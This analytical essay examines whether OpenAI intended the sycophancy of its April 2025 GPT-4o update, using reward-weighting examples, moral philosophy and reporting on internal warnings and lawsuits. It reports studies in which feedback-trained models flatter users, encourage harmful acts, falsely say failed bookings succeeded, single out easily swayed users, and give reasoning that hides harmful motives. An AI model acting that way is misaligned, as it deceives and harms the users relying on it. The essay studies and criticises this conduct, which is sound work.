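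A firm can act for a reason that most of its executives reject. For example, three executives might vote separately on whether flattery brings users back and whether the firm should do whatever brings users back. Ana accepts both claims, Ben accepts only the first, and Carla accepts only the second. Both claims pass by two votes to one. If the firm acts on the results, it will set out to flatter users in order to bring them back, though only Ana thinks it should.

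No reporting describes a vote like this at OpenAI. Still, if companies can have intentions, Bratman's account suggests looking for them in the plans that guide what staff do next. OpenAI's October 2025 goal for daily active users fits this description because it gave teams something to plan toward. The rule against sycophancy was just as official, but no launch test checked compliance with it, so it did little to guide the decision to release the April model.

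Companies are also less likely than individuals to notice when their aims conflict. A person who realizes he has promised to be in two places at once will usually change one of the plans. In a company, one team can write a rule against flattery and another can choose a metric that rewards it, without either noticing the conflict.

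## Whether flattery was the means by which the metrics rose

The doctrine of double effect sometimes allows a person to accept a harm that comes with a benefit, but not to use the harm to get the benefit. It therefore matters why users liked the April 2025 candidate in OpenAI's A/B test. If they came back because the model flattered them, the flattery was the means of raising the return rate rather than a by-product.

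Something can be the means to a result without anyone having chosen it as the means. Suppose a publisher tests three covers for a thriller in a few shops and prints the one that sells best. It sells best because buyers mistake the book for one by a famous author, but the publisher doesn't know this and thinks buyers like the red lettering. The buyers' confusion is a causal means, a step between the publisher's choice and the higher sales. It would be an intended means only if the publisher had picked the cover because it would confuse them.

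To show that OpenAI's metrics rose through flattery, a critic needs evidence that the company's use of approval favored a more flattering model and that the flattery led users to rate the model higher or return more often. Outside researchers have found some evidence for both claims.

### A worked example

Suppose a company scores answers with a primary signal for quality and a second signal for user feedback. All the numbers in this example are invented. A candid answer scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.5 on user feedback, while a flattering answer to the same question scores 0.5 and 0.9. If user feedback has a weight of w and the primary signal has the remaining 1 − w, the totals are:

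candid: 0.8(1 − w) + 0.5w = 0.8 − 0.3w

flattering: 0.5(1 − w) + 0.9w = 0.5 + 0.4w

The totals are equal when 0.7w = 0.3, so the flattering answer wins once w exceeds 3/7, or about 0.43.

The trained model does not switch from one answer to the other at that point, because the company also penalizes it for drifting from the starting model. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* gives the exact solution to this trade-off. After ideal training, the probability of each answer is proportional to

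(its probability in the starting model) × exp(reward/β)

where β is the weight of the penalty, as before. (The paper itself uses β for the inverse of this quantity.)

Suppose the starting model gives the two answers equally often and β is 0.1. At w = 0.2, the flattering answer trails by 0.16. Since exp(−0.16/0.1) is about 0.20, the model gives 0.20 flattering answers for every candid one, or 17% of the total. At w = 0.5, the flattering answer leads by 0.05. Since exp(0.05/0.1) is about 1.65, flattering answers make up 62% of the total.

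| Weight on user feedback (w) | Candid total | Flattering total | Flattering answers after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 5% |
| 0.2 | 0.74 | 0.58 | 17% |
| 3/7 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.70 | 62% |
| 0.8 | 0.56 | 0.82 | 93% |

At w = 0.2, the candid answer wins comfortably, but the model flatters more than three times as often as it would if user feedback had no weight.

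When the company raises w from 0.2 to 0.5, the average feedback score rises from 0.57 to 0.75 and the average primary score falls from 0.75 to 0.61. Only the share of flattering answers changes, so flattery accounts for the whole rise in feedback. Flattery is a causal means here even if the engineers who set w thought only about giving users what they like.

If the starting model flatters in only 10% of its answers, the same two weights produce flattery in about 2% and 15% of answers instead of 17% and 62%.

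The formula also applies to the earlier example, in which users choose the flattering answer 55 times in 100. The usual method of turning choices into rewards would give that answer a reward ln(55/45), or about 0.20, higher than the other answer's. If the starting model gives both answers equally often and β is 1, the trained model flatters 55% of the time, the same rate at which users choose flattery. If β is 0.1, it flatters 88% of the time.

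### Selecting a model without training on the metric

A company can get a similar result without using user feedback in training. If its engineers train several candidates on the primary signal alone, the candidates will still differ somewhat by accident. Suppose that one candidate in five is noticeably flattering, and that a flattering candidate always wins the A/B test whenever one is included. A company that tries one candidate then has a 20% chance of launching a flattering model. With four candidates the chance is 59%, and with ten it is 89%. Real tests are noisier, so the effect would be weaker.

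*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* gives a formula for the case described earlier, in which engineers keep the best-scoring of N answers. The increase in any behavior equals

N × covariance(behavior, U^(N−1))

where U is the share of answers that score no better than the one in question. A fraction raised to a high power is close to zero unless the fraction is close to 1, so when N is large, what matters is how common the behavior is among the very best-scoring answers. If flattery is more common there than elsewhere, selection increases it.

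Choosing among a few finished models has a weaker effect, but if each new model is built on the last one chosen, small increases in flattery can add up over several updates.

Selection also makes the source of the flattery less important. OpenAI's April update changed the use of both memory and ratings. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, tested 14 models and found that placing a user profile just before the question increased inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points. Training for a friendly tone may have a similar effect. *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* compared ordinary and warm versions of models on the same questions, with and without a user's mistaken guess, and found the warm versions more sycophantic. Even if changes like these, rather than the thumbs ratings, produced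 some of the April candidate's flattery, the A/B test could still have favored the candidate because of it.

### Whether people prefer answers that agree with them

Eighteen months before the update, *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2023) examined 15,000 pairs of answers from a dataset in which crowdworkers had picked the more helpful one. The researchers had GPT-4 compare each pair on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful or assertive, and then estimated how much each feature affected the workers' choices. No single feature changed an answer's chance of being picked by more than about 6%. Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, but the workers also favored truthful answers.

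Sharma and colleagues, most of them at the AI company Anthropic, then tested the effect of optimizing for such preferences. They used the reward model behind Anthropic's Claude 2, which the company had trained partly on these choices. When they used it to pick the best of up to 32 answers, a chatbot became less likely to repeat a user's mistake. But during its own reinforcement learning, Claude 2 became more likely to repeat such mistakes and to give biased feedback on work that the user claimed to like. They also had the reward model score persuasive answers that endorsed a popular misconception and helpful answers that corrected it. The correction usually scored higher, but for the hardest misconceptions the model gave the false answer the higher score 45% of the time.

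More recent work suggests that the preference for agreement is modest overall and strong in some situations. Bhattacharjee and colleagues, who work at Meta, graded more than 41,000 examples from three datasets of human choices. In the crowdworker dataset that Sharma and colleagues had used, people preferred the more agreeable answer 35.5% of the time and the less agreeable one 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points in votes from Chatbot Arena, the site later renamed LM Arena, and only 1.5 points in a dataset designed to capture values in five countries. Much of the preference was harmless, because people were choosing answers that agreed with a user who was right.

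The datasets differed most when the user was wrong about a moral or personal matter. In those cases, Arena voters favored the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points, while annotators in the five-country dataset slightly disfavored it. Arena voters judge answers to their own questions, so they resemble ChatGPT users more closely than paid annotators do. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* conjectures that this might matter because someone who holds a mistaken belief may prefer an answer that shares it, while an independent rater has no attachment to the belief.

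The same paper measured how often reward models favor agreement. For each question in which a user suggested a wrong answer, the researchers generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected them, then scored the responses with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30 to 40% of questions, the agreeing responses scored higher on average. Selecting the highest-scoring answers made the model more sycophantic on those questions and less sycophantic on the others. A company that rewards approval may therefore make its model more honest about some things and more flattering about others, and an average over all questions can hide the difference.

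In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) doubt that preferences are the main cause of sycophancy. They took three small models whose developers had released a copy from every stage of training, and gave each copy three tests of sycophancy. Training on preferences raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. After supervised fine-tuning, the earlier stage in which models learn from example answers, scores were already at least 92% of what they would be after preference training. Yang and colleagues conclude that developers' choices of data may be more to blame than users' tastes.

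This is good evidence that a model can be sycophantic before anyone rewards it for approval, but weaker evidence about why one version of GPT-4o flattered people so much more than the previous version in April 2025. The three open models had learned from fixed sets of comparisons, not from ongoing ratings by their own users. The two findings are also compatible, because the reward in the formula above multiplies whatever flattery the starting model already has.

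### Training on users' ratings

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) studied thumbs ratings directly, though with simulated users. The researchers started with a small Llama model that had already had safety training. Other language models played the users and gave its answers a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The researchers trained the model on these ratings, collected new ones and repeated the process.

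In one setting, users told a chatbot therapist that they wanted to do something harmful, and gave a thumbs-up if it supported them. Within a few rounds of training, the model learned to encourage them. In another, a booking tool failed without the user seeing the error, and the model learned to claim that the booking had gone through. When the researchers screened such conversations out of the training data, it learned instead to talk the user out of the trip, for example by mentioning bad weather.

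Williams and colleagues then made only 2% of the therapist's users "gameable", meaning they would reward harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognize these users from hints about their character. It encouraged them and gave nearly everyone else sensible advice. Standard tests of sycophancy showed little or no change. Much of the harmful behavior remained even when the researchers drew up to 75% of the training data from ordinary safety datasets.

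The experiment shows what training can do if a few users reward harmful answers. It does not show how many real people do so, because the researchers decided how the simulated users would respond. An A/B test that averages over all users could look excellent while the model treats a small group badly.

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a test in which a company gave real users one of three versions of a chatbot. In training the versions, the company had given no weight, moderate weight or large weight to how likely people were to leave a "love" reaction. Each version answered at least a million prompts. The more weight the reaction had, the more "love" reactions the chatbot received. But the version with the largest weight also began to end conversations unnecessarily, perhaps because people like to reward a friendly goodbye.

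This is close to a real-life version of the worked example, since the company changed one weight and measured the result among its users. But the unwanted behavior it found was not flattery, and would not have helped anyone who wanted longer conversations. Engineers who reward approval can expect the model to earn it in some unwelcome way, but they may not be able to predict which.

### Whether flattery brings people back

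Most of this research concerns which answers people approve of, but OpenAI also cared about whether people came back. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran three experiments with a total of 2,405 people for *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. In one, 800 participants each discussed a past conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight exchanges. Some used a sycophantic version that endorsed their actions about as often as leading commercial models do, and others used a version that did not endorse them.

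Across the experiments, people rated the sycophantic answers 9 to 15% higher in quality. They trusted the sycophantic model more, and in two of the experiments they rated their likelihood of using it again 13% higher. They also became more convinced that they were in the right and less willing to apologize or make amends.

OpenAI's customers may have been attached to GPT-4o's friendly manner, and one of the experiments helps to separate this warmth from flattery. Cheng and colleagues varied the tone of the answer independently of whether it took the user's side. Taking the user's side raised both quality ratings and people's stated likelihood of returning, while a warm, human-like tone had no significant effect on either. This suggests that validation can attract people even without a friendly style, at least when they want advice about a quarrel.

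Cheng and colleagues conclude that sycophancy "drives engagement", but they measured only what people said they would do after a single session. They also compared answers that took the user's side with answers that disapproved, and included no neutral answer, so one can't tell how much of the difference came from the appeal of flattery and how much from annoyance at criticism. The work also came too late to warn OpenAI, since Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) first reported two of the three experiments in October 2025.

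A longer experiment gives little support to the idea that people stay with a flattering chatbot. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) recruited 1,400 American adults and assigned most of them to discuss personal problems with a sycophantic, challenging or neutral chatbot in 12 sessions over three weeks. About 84% of those assigned a chatbot finished all 12 sessions, and the dropout rate did not differ significantly between the groups. But the participants came from a platform that pays people to take part in studies, so they had a reason to continue whether or not they liked the chatbot.

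*Characterizing the spiral*, an article on delusions associated with AI, cites a study by Moore and colleagues in which conversations tended to continue when a chatbot endorsed a user's delusions. The endorsements may have kept people talking, or people already absorbed in a delusion may have talked longer and drawn more endorsements.

These metrics measure different things. A thumbs rating comes only from users who choose to click, and it applies to one answer. A head-to-head choice makes users compare answers, so it can reveal a preference too slight to prompt a thumbs rating. Daily return depends on everything about a product, including new features and the user's habits, and nobody can trace it to a particular answer. Flattery could easily win head-to-head choices without raising daily return. It could also raise return for a month and lower it later, once people stopped trusting the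 praise.

The most direct public evidence on how often users actually return each day is still the April A/B test. The sycophantic candidate won that test, though perhaps for reasons other than its sycophancy.

### Data that would separate flattery from usefulness

No public data show how much of GPT-4o's growth, including the reported rise under LUPO, came from flattery and how much from usefulness. Asking users why they came back wouldn't settle this. Participants in Cheng and colleagues' study often called the sycophantic model "objective" or "fair", so someone who returned for validation might sincerely say they returned for good advice.

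A company could find out by varying flattery and capability separately. It could give one group of users its current model, a second group the same model with an instruction to flatter, a third a more capable model, and a fourth the more capable model with the same instruction. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 40%, 42%, 43% and 45% of these groups, respectively, return the next day. Flattery then accounts for two points of the fourth group's five-point gain over the first, and capability for three. If the fourth group's rate were 47%, flattery and capability would be reinforcing each other, and it would make no sense to divide the whole gain between them.

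The test would have to run for months to show whether the effect lasts. The company should also analyze requests for personal advice separately from questions whose answers users can check. Following Williams and colleagues, it should look for small groups of users whom the model treats differently.

OpenAI may already have relevant data from the withdrawal. It changed the system prompt on the night of 27 April but left the underlying model and its abilities in place until the rollback began the next day. A change in users' behavior in those hours would be weak evidence of how the flattery had affected them, because the period was short, ran from a weekend into a Monday and coincided with heavy publicity. The rollback reached free users before paying ones, which would allow another brief comparison.

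OpenAI's tests before the launch probably could not have shown whether flattery raised the metrics. The company wrote in its May postmortem that its A/B tests "didn’t have the right signals" to show in enough detail how sycophantic the model was. If so, the people who approved the launch could see that users liked the candidate model and returned to it, but not whether flattery was the reason.

### What the mechanism shows about the people who chose the target

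Someone who optimizes for a number leaves the method of raising it to the optimization process, a little like a sales director who tells an agent to win a contract and leaves the details to him. If the agent wins it with a bribe, the bribe is the causal means, but the director may or may not have intended it. For example, if she hired him because he is good at bribing people, bribery is her intended means. If she forbade bribes and sincerely expected him to obey, it is not, although she can be at fault for failing to check.

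She may also have been indifferent, and happy for him to use whatever worked. This case is harder to classify. Her plan didn't depend on bribery, since an honest sale would have suited her equally well, so on Bratman's account she did not intend it. But the bribery wasn't a side effect either, because she left the choice of means to the agent and he chose a bribe. A manager who wants the number of daily users to rise and doesn't care how is in much the same position if flattery turns out to be what raises it.

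OpenAI's published rules forbade flattery, so officially the company resembled the director who forbids bribes. But it launched the update without testing for sycophancy, and a director who never checks her agent's expenses may not care much about the rule. The company's position is worse than the director's in one respect, because a human agent who pays a bribe shares the blame for it and a training procedure can't.

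A model's written reasoning wouldn't show what its developers intended. Williams and colleagues also point out that it may not reflect how the model arrives at its answer. When they had some of their trained models write out their reasoning before answering, the reasoning almost always justified harmful advice on the grounds of the user's well-being, and seldom included an openly harmful motive.

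The distinction between causal and intended means affects how one applies the doctrine of double effect. If the doctrine's condition about means refers to causal means, the publisher violated it by printing a cover that confused people. That seems too harsh, since he had no way of knowing that it would. If the condition refers to intended means, he did nothing wrong, but then it adds little to the separate requirement that a person not intend the bad effect. Either way, a critic who accuses OpenAI's managers of using flattery has to show what they believed about why the numbers rose.

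A causal means can become an intended one when people learn how it works. If the publisher discovers the confusion and reprints the book with the same cover because the confusion sells copies, he is now using it. If he keeps the cover only to avoid delaying the printing, he is knowingly letting buyers make a mistake but not using their mistake to sell books.

A company that learns that flattery is raising its metrics can correct for it without giving up user feedback. In the worked example with w = 0.5, it could subtract 0.05 from the reward of every flattering answer. The two answers would then tie, and the model would flatter no more often than the starting model did. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* proves that a penalty of this kind is the smallest change that stops training from increasing sycophancy, provided the company can reliably detect sycophancy. The penalty would lower the average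 feedback score from 0.75 to 0.70. If managers knew this and rejected the penalty to keep the extra 0.05, they would be relying on flattery to reach their target, which would make it their intended means.

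## What OpenAI's staff knew, and what the company did once it knew

Whether anyone at OpenAI came to rely on flattery depends on what people there knew and when.

Suppose a pub's new clock is ten minutes slow because the fitter set it wrong. Customers stay for another drink, and some miss the last bus. At first this is an accident. In the second week a barman tells the landlord, who leaves the clock as it is. From then on, the missed buses are partly the landlord's choice.

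An effect that starts as an accident can become a choice when someone keeps it. The landlord's reason for keeping it still matters, as the publisher's did with the misleading cover. The landlord may be tolerating the missed buses until the fitter can come, or he may have looked at the takings and decided not to call the fitter.

### Warnings before the update

OpenAI's staff were arguing about emotional dependence on chatbots five years before the April update. In 2020, Replika, an app for creating AI friends, was using OpenAI's language model. Many users fell in love with their companions. When Replika began to charge for erotic messages, distressed users wrote that they needed the companions to manage depression and suicidal feelings, according to Steven Adler, who worked on safety at OpenAI. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Gretchen Krueger, the policy researcher, tested how the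 model handled such subjects and found some of its answers disturbing. In memos and on Slack, she and others argued that supplying Replika was risky. Colleagues replied that adults should be free to do as they liked. The two companies eventually stopped working together, and in 2021 OpenAI banned developers from using its tools for adult content.

Krueger told the reporters that some harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen." She spoke under her own name about debates she took part in, and the change of policy fits her account. But she said this after the harm had occurred, and the memos are not public. She had warned that chatbots trained to keep people coming back would put some of them at risk. Someone could be sure of that without knowing whether a particular update would flatter people.

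Others had described the problem of flattery more exactly. In 2021 the researcher Ajeya Cotra warned of "sycophant models" that "single-mindedly pursue human approval". OpenAI's competitor Anthropic developed a test for sycophancy in 2022, and Georgetown Law links to two public sets of test materials, one of them Anthropic's. OpenAI was still working on its own tests in April 2025, which astounded some AI experts. This evidence doesn't prove that the people who approved the update had read Cotra or seen Anthropic's test, but it makes sycophancy very hard to call unforeseeable. A test of whether a model agrees with users' opinions might still have missed extravagant praise for their business plans.

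OpenAI had also begun to study its own users. Its safety researchers joined a team from MIT in the autumn of 2024, after testers of a humanlike voice mode had told the chatbot "I'll miss you". Together they analyzed survey answers from more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and ran a month-long study of 981 people. They were surprised to find that the voice made no difference. The people who used ChatGPT most had, on average, the worst mental and social outcomes.

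Lonely people may use a chatbot more, so this result doesn't prove that heavy use harms anyone. But the researchers released it in March 2025, a month before OpenAI launched a model partly because people came back to it more often. Anyone who had read the study had reason to doubt that more use was always a good sign.

Schechner and colleagues report a warning that overusing user signals could make GPT-4o unsafe. This warning is the closest to the cause of the April problem but the hardest to check, because they do not name their sources for it or say who received it and when.

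Other complaints did reach the top of the company, but they were too general to predict flattery. In May 2024 a departing leader of OpenAI's superalignment team, which worked on controlling future AI systems, wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". According to *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), a lawsuit over a user's death, Altman agreed, replying that "we have a lot more to do". Fox Business' *5 most explosive claims from Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI, Sam Altman* describes an email to the board that Florida attributes to Jan Leike, the head of the same team, saying that OpenAI put product and revenue first and safety third. Executives who hear such complaints have more reason to check a new model carefully, but they still don't know what is wrong with it.

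In March 2025, Altman and other leaders received a wave of emails from people who said ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was explaining the mysteries of the universe to them. Altman forwarded the emails to a few lieutenants and asked them to look into it. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told the Times that this "got it on our radar" as "new behaviour we hadn't seen before".

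Kwon, a senior executive, spoke on the record and had little to gain from the admission, so it is safe to say that OpenAI's leaders knew a month before the update that ChatGPT was affecting some people strangely. They didn't know how many people were affected. The company's investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, and did not yet search conversations for signs of distress.

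The April flattery was therefore a foreseeable accident. People at OpenAI had predicted harm from chatbots of this kind and had seen early signs of it, but there is no evidence from before the company tested the April candidates that anyone expected the update to make the model so much more sycophantic.

### What the testers knew about HH

HH, the candidate that won the A/B test, still had to pass a vibe check by Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone. According to one member, the team thought HH felt off because it was too eager to keep conversations going and validated people in over-the-top language. Three employees said the team created a Slack channel to discuss this sycophancy. OpenAI released HH anyway, and Altman announced on X that the update had "improved both intelligence and personality".

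OpenAI wrote in its May postmortem that sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged" in hands-on testing, because some testers were more concerned about the change in tone and style. But a team that discussed sycophancy on Slack would seem to have flagged it.

Both accounts could be true if the channel came later. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe it before the decision to launch, which suggests it existed first, but they give no date. Both could also be true if the channel dealt with GPT-4o in general. OpenAI says in the same postmortem that it had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while", and users had been complaining about the March version.

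OpenAI may also be relying on the word "explicitly". Testers could have written in their formal review that the tone was wrong and used the word "sycophancy" only among themselves. OpenAI's sentence would then be accurate but misleading, because a complaint that a model validates people in over-the-top language is a complaint about sycophancy even if it doesn't use the word.

One account may also be wrong. The employees spoke to the Times after months of everyone calling the episode sycophancy, and they may have remembered a vague discussion of tone as more specific than it was. OpenAI published its postmortem four days after it began the rollback, perhaps before it had found every relevant conversation. It also had an interest in an account in which nobody had named the problem. The Decoder writes that managers overrode an internal team's warning about sycophancy, but it is relaying the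 Times's reporting, so its article isn't independent evidence.

Most likely, the testers noticed the flattery and the decision-makers heard about it, if at all, as a doubt about tone. According to both accounts, people whose job was to judge the model's manner disliked it, and OpenAI gave more weight to the users who liked it. Joanne Jang, the head of Model Behavior, later said on Reddit that the company "didn't bake in enough nuance" when it incorporated user feedback. Her remark is about how OpenAI trained the model, so it doesn't help establish what her team reported.

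How much OpenAI was at fault depends on who had read the channel. If a manager saw colleagues call HH sycophantic and approved it without a test, he knew of a specific danger and his decision was close to reckless. If the discussion never left the team, the company was careless, because it employed people to notice such problems but had no reliable way to hear from them. Even a reckless decision would not show that anyone wanted the flattery, and OpenAI did not keep HH.

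### Knowledge that nobody had put together

By 24 April, different people at OpenAI knew different things. Altman and Kwon knew about the emails. The engineers who added the thumbs ratings knew that the update rewarded approval in a new way. The Model Behavior team knew how HH talked, and whoever analyzed the A/B test knew that people returned to HH more often. Someone who had all these facts could have guessed that the model was flattering people and that they liked it, but there may have been no such person. Hill and Valentino-DeVries write that OpenAI "started to put the puzzle pieces together" only with the help of the MIT study, the failed update and reports of users' troubling conversations.

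Whether OpenAI knew depends on whose knowledge counts as the company's. If any employee's knowledge counts, then it knew. But by that standard, a large company would know many things that nobody in a position to act had ever heard about. If only top managers' knowledge counts, they have a reason to hear as little as possible.

Counting a person's knowledge as the company's makes more sense if their job includes dealing with that kind of information. By this rule, OpenAI knew what its testers noticed about HH, because it had asked them to look for faults before the launch. The private suspicions of an engineer in another department would not count, at least until he told someone who could act on them.

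The rule does not combine separate pieces of knowledge into a conclusion that nobody drew. Suppose one barman knows that the clock is slow and another knows when the last bus leaves, but neither realizes that customers are missing it. The landlord may be to blame for running a pub where the staff don't talk to each other, but the pub isn't knowingly stranding people. Likewise, the scattered knowledge at OpenAI before the launch better supports a charge of carelessness than one of knowingly releasing a sycophantic model.

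In a July 2026 lawsuit, a man with bipolar disorder alleges that OpenAI was aware of his condition because he had repeatedly told ChatGPT about it, according to The Straits Times' *California man with bipolar disorder says ChatGPT fuelled delusions*. OpenAI's employees may never have read those messages. If a company could search conversations for signs of illness and doesn't, that can be a serious fault, but it is different from knowing that a user is ill. OpenAI said that it was reviewing the filing and that it trains ChatGPT to recognize distress and guide people toward help.

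OpenAI's knowledge is much easier to establish from the end of April 2025, because by then its chief executive had announced that the model was too sycophantic.

### The return to GG

OpenAI restored GG, the March version, although Altman's complaint about sycophancy had covered it too. In its May postmortem, the company called GG "an earlier version of GPT‑4o with more balanced responses". That description is fair compared with HH, but it leaves out Altman's complaint about GG.

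This was the first time that people in charge knew of the sycophancy, had a less sycophantic alternative, and kept the sycophancy anyway. They could have gone back to an earlier version, but they would have lost GG's technical gains. From the end of April, therefore, OpenAI was choosing to leave some sycophancy in ChatGPT. The choice was defensible at first, because the company urgently needed to remove a much worse model and hundreds of millions of people had already used GG for a month. Like the landlord waiting for the fitter, OpenAI seems to have kept the fault in spite of its effects.

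That defense weakened as the months passed. GPT-4o remained the default model until 7 August, about 100 days after the rollback. OpenAI did declare a "code orange" over sycophancy in the spring and devote more resources to it, according to Schechner and colleagues, and it hurried to finish its tests. In June Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, gave an internal presentation on protecting vulnerable users, and colleagues afterwards told him stories about their own relatives and friends.

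Outsiders could not tell how well OpenAI's fixes were working. At the end of July, Georgetown Law observed that the company had published only high-level summaries of them and had not arranged independent verification. It also quoted a spokeswoman who said OpenAI was trying to reduce the ways ChatGPT "might unintentionally reinforce or amplify" negative behavior. OpenAI probably did not want this effect, but it had known for three months that the model was prone to it and had continued to supply the model.

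Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. The reporters do not say how many of these people were using GG, and a crisis during a conversation may have other causes.

### GPT-4o for paying subscribers

In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which it described as "less effusively agreeable" and which pushed back against delusional thinking. The change counts in the company's favor because OpenAI made it even though some customers were bound to find the new model cold. In October a Stanford laboratory and Common Sense Media compared the two models and found GPT-5 better at detecting mental health problems. Nina Vasan, the laboratory's director, said GPT-5 still could not detect harmful patterns over a long conversation. OpenAI replied that it had made its safeguards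 more reliable in such conversations.

OpenAI then brought GPT-4o back for subscribers who missed it, even though a less sycophantic model was already in service. This is the strongest evidence for calling the sycophancy a choice, and it doesn't depend on unnamed sources. During a livestream in October, Altman called GPT-4o "a model that some users really love" and one "that was causing some users harm that they really didn't want", and he promised to keep it available to paying adults.

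By then OpenAI had also estimated how many people were at risk. After it released GPT-5, Heidecke's team analyzed a sample of conversations and found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of users, and heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT in 0.15%. With 800 million people using ChatGPT each week, those shares are about 560,000 and 1.2 million people. The sample could not show how many of them the chatbot had made worse, or how many would have been ill anyway.

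OpenAI did add protections. It sent some conversations to models it considered safer, encouraged breaks during long sessions, and set up alerts for parents. Some subscribers also had serious reasons for wanting GPT-4o. One man told the Wall Street Journal that it had talked him out of a suicide attempt. A company may weigh benefits like this against the harm and keep a product, but it has then chosen to accept the remaining harm and can no longer call it an accident.

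OpenAI retired GPT-4o in February 2026 and gave declining traffic as its reason. The Decoder, citing the Journal, reports another reason, which is that officials had said in internal meetings that they found it difficult to contain the model's potential for harm and preferred to move people to safer models. A later Decoder article, *Stalking victim sues OpenAI, claiming ChatGPT fueled her ex-partner's delusions*, puts this more strongly, reporting that executives admitted they "hadn't gotten a handle on" the harm.

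Both versions are second-hand, and neither includes the date of the meetings. If officials began to doubt in the autumn that they could make the model safe, OpenAI went on selling it for months afterward, but if they reached that view in January, they acted on it within weeks.

### The memos of October and December 2025

In October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared another "code orange". He told all employees that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the new, safer version of the chatbot wasn't connecting with users. He linked to a memo whose goals included a 5% rise in daily active users by the end of the year. Four employees with access to the company's Slack described the message to the Times. Schechner and colleagues also report an October "code orange" in which executives pushed staff to speed up ChatGPT's growth.

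Before the April launch, people at OpenAI may not have connected flattery with growth. By October, Turley had connected the safer model with weaker appeal, and he set a growth target in the same message. He did not tell anyone to restore the flattery, and a team can win users in harmless ways, such as making the product faster. But a manager who sets a target in these circumstances knows that some of the easiest ways to meet it may be the ones the company has just given up, so he needs more than good intentions to protect the safety work.

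OpenAI responded that it had dealt with the danger first. In mid-October Altman wrote that the company had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues", and OpenAI let users choose a personality such as "candid", "quirky" or "friendly". That month it also said that changes to GPT-5 had led to a 65% drop in the rate of responses that did not fully comply with a mental health guide the company had written itself. Gizmodo's *OpenAI’s ‘Code Red’ Crisis Memo Teases New Model and Ads in ChatGPT* reports that OpenAI also planned a system to predict users' ages and apply suitable settings to minors.

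In December, Altman sent a memo of his own declaring a "code red". He told staff to pause side projects for eight weeks and said the first priority was to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals", so that it would top rankings like LM Arena. He also wanted more personalization, which some doctors suspect worsens users' mental health problems. This memo is better documented than the October message because the Journal obtained it.

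Schechner and colleagues interpret this as an order to increase the use of one-click feedback, which had helped make GPT-4o sycophantic. However, "better" need not mean "more", and OpenAI said it had adjusted its training so that feedback would not become too powerful. Altman was keeping a cause of the earlier problem while claiming to have its effect under control. There is nothing wrong with that if the adjustment works, which could be tested by comparing sycophancy scores for the models OpenAI trained before and after the memo.

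In April 2025 OpenAI could say that it had not realized how much approval ratings might distort the model. The memo rules out that excuse for any model trained after December that flatters people for the same reason.

### What the lawsuits have disclosed

Plaintiffs have made much stronger claims than journalists about what OpenAI knew. Florida became the first state to sue when it filed its Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) on 1 June. The state calls sycophancy "a design feature" and alleges that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to act like a friend so that adolescents would use it more. It alleges that this was reckless "at very best" and willful at worst, and that Altman personally chose which features went into production and approved the harmful conduct.

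If Florida proved all this, it would be hard to argue that the sycophancy was an accident at any stage. But the state makes its allegations on "information and belief", except those about the defendants' public statements. Its lawyers cite published research and advocacy reports to support the passages on sycophancy. They do not quote messages in which OpenAI's managers discuss flattery as a way to keep users.

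The eight states that sued in October 2026 allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be agreeable and engaging so that people would trust it. Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026) notes that no court has established these claims. OpenAI answered that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections", according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), and it had introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers that August. *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws* (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, December 2026) still described the states' claims about ChatGPT's design as allegations.

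Litigation in a different case made internal OpenAI documents public in September 2026, as Katz (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s Head of ChatGPT Warned Publishers Faced an ‘Existential Threat’*. The documents concern AI's effect on news publishers, not sycophancy, but they include private warnings by the manager who oversaw the April update. No comparable messages about HH appear to have become public by early December 2026.

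In July 2025, Georgetown Law asked what OpenAI's internal messages showed the company knew about sycophancy, and who had authorized the April release. Turley oversaw the update, but OpenAI has not said publicly who made the final decision or whether that person had seen the testers' Slack channel.

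## What recommender systems show about metrics and their side effects

Few of OpenAI's internal messages about the April update are public, but many of Facebook's from a similar dispute are. In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager, disclosed a large collection of the company's documents to regulators and Congress. Facebook and YouTube both use recommender systems, which choose and rank what each user sees, usually by predicting how the user will respond. Each company adopted a metric that it said would serve users better than the old one, and employees at each then warned that the ranking was spreading harmful content.

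### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

In January 2018 Facebook changed how it ranked posts in the News Feed. Mosseri (2018) announced in *Bringing People Closer Together* that the company would favor posts that started conversations, especially between friends and family. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, said that watching videos passively was worse for people's well-being than interacting with others. He expected the time people spent on Facebook to fall.

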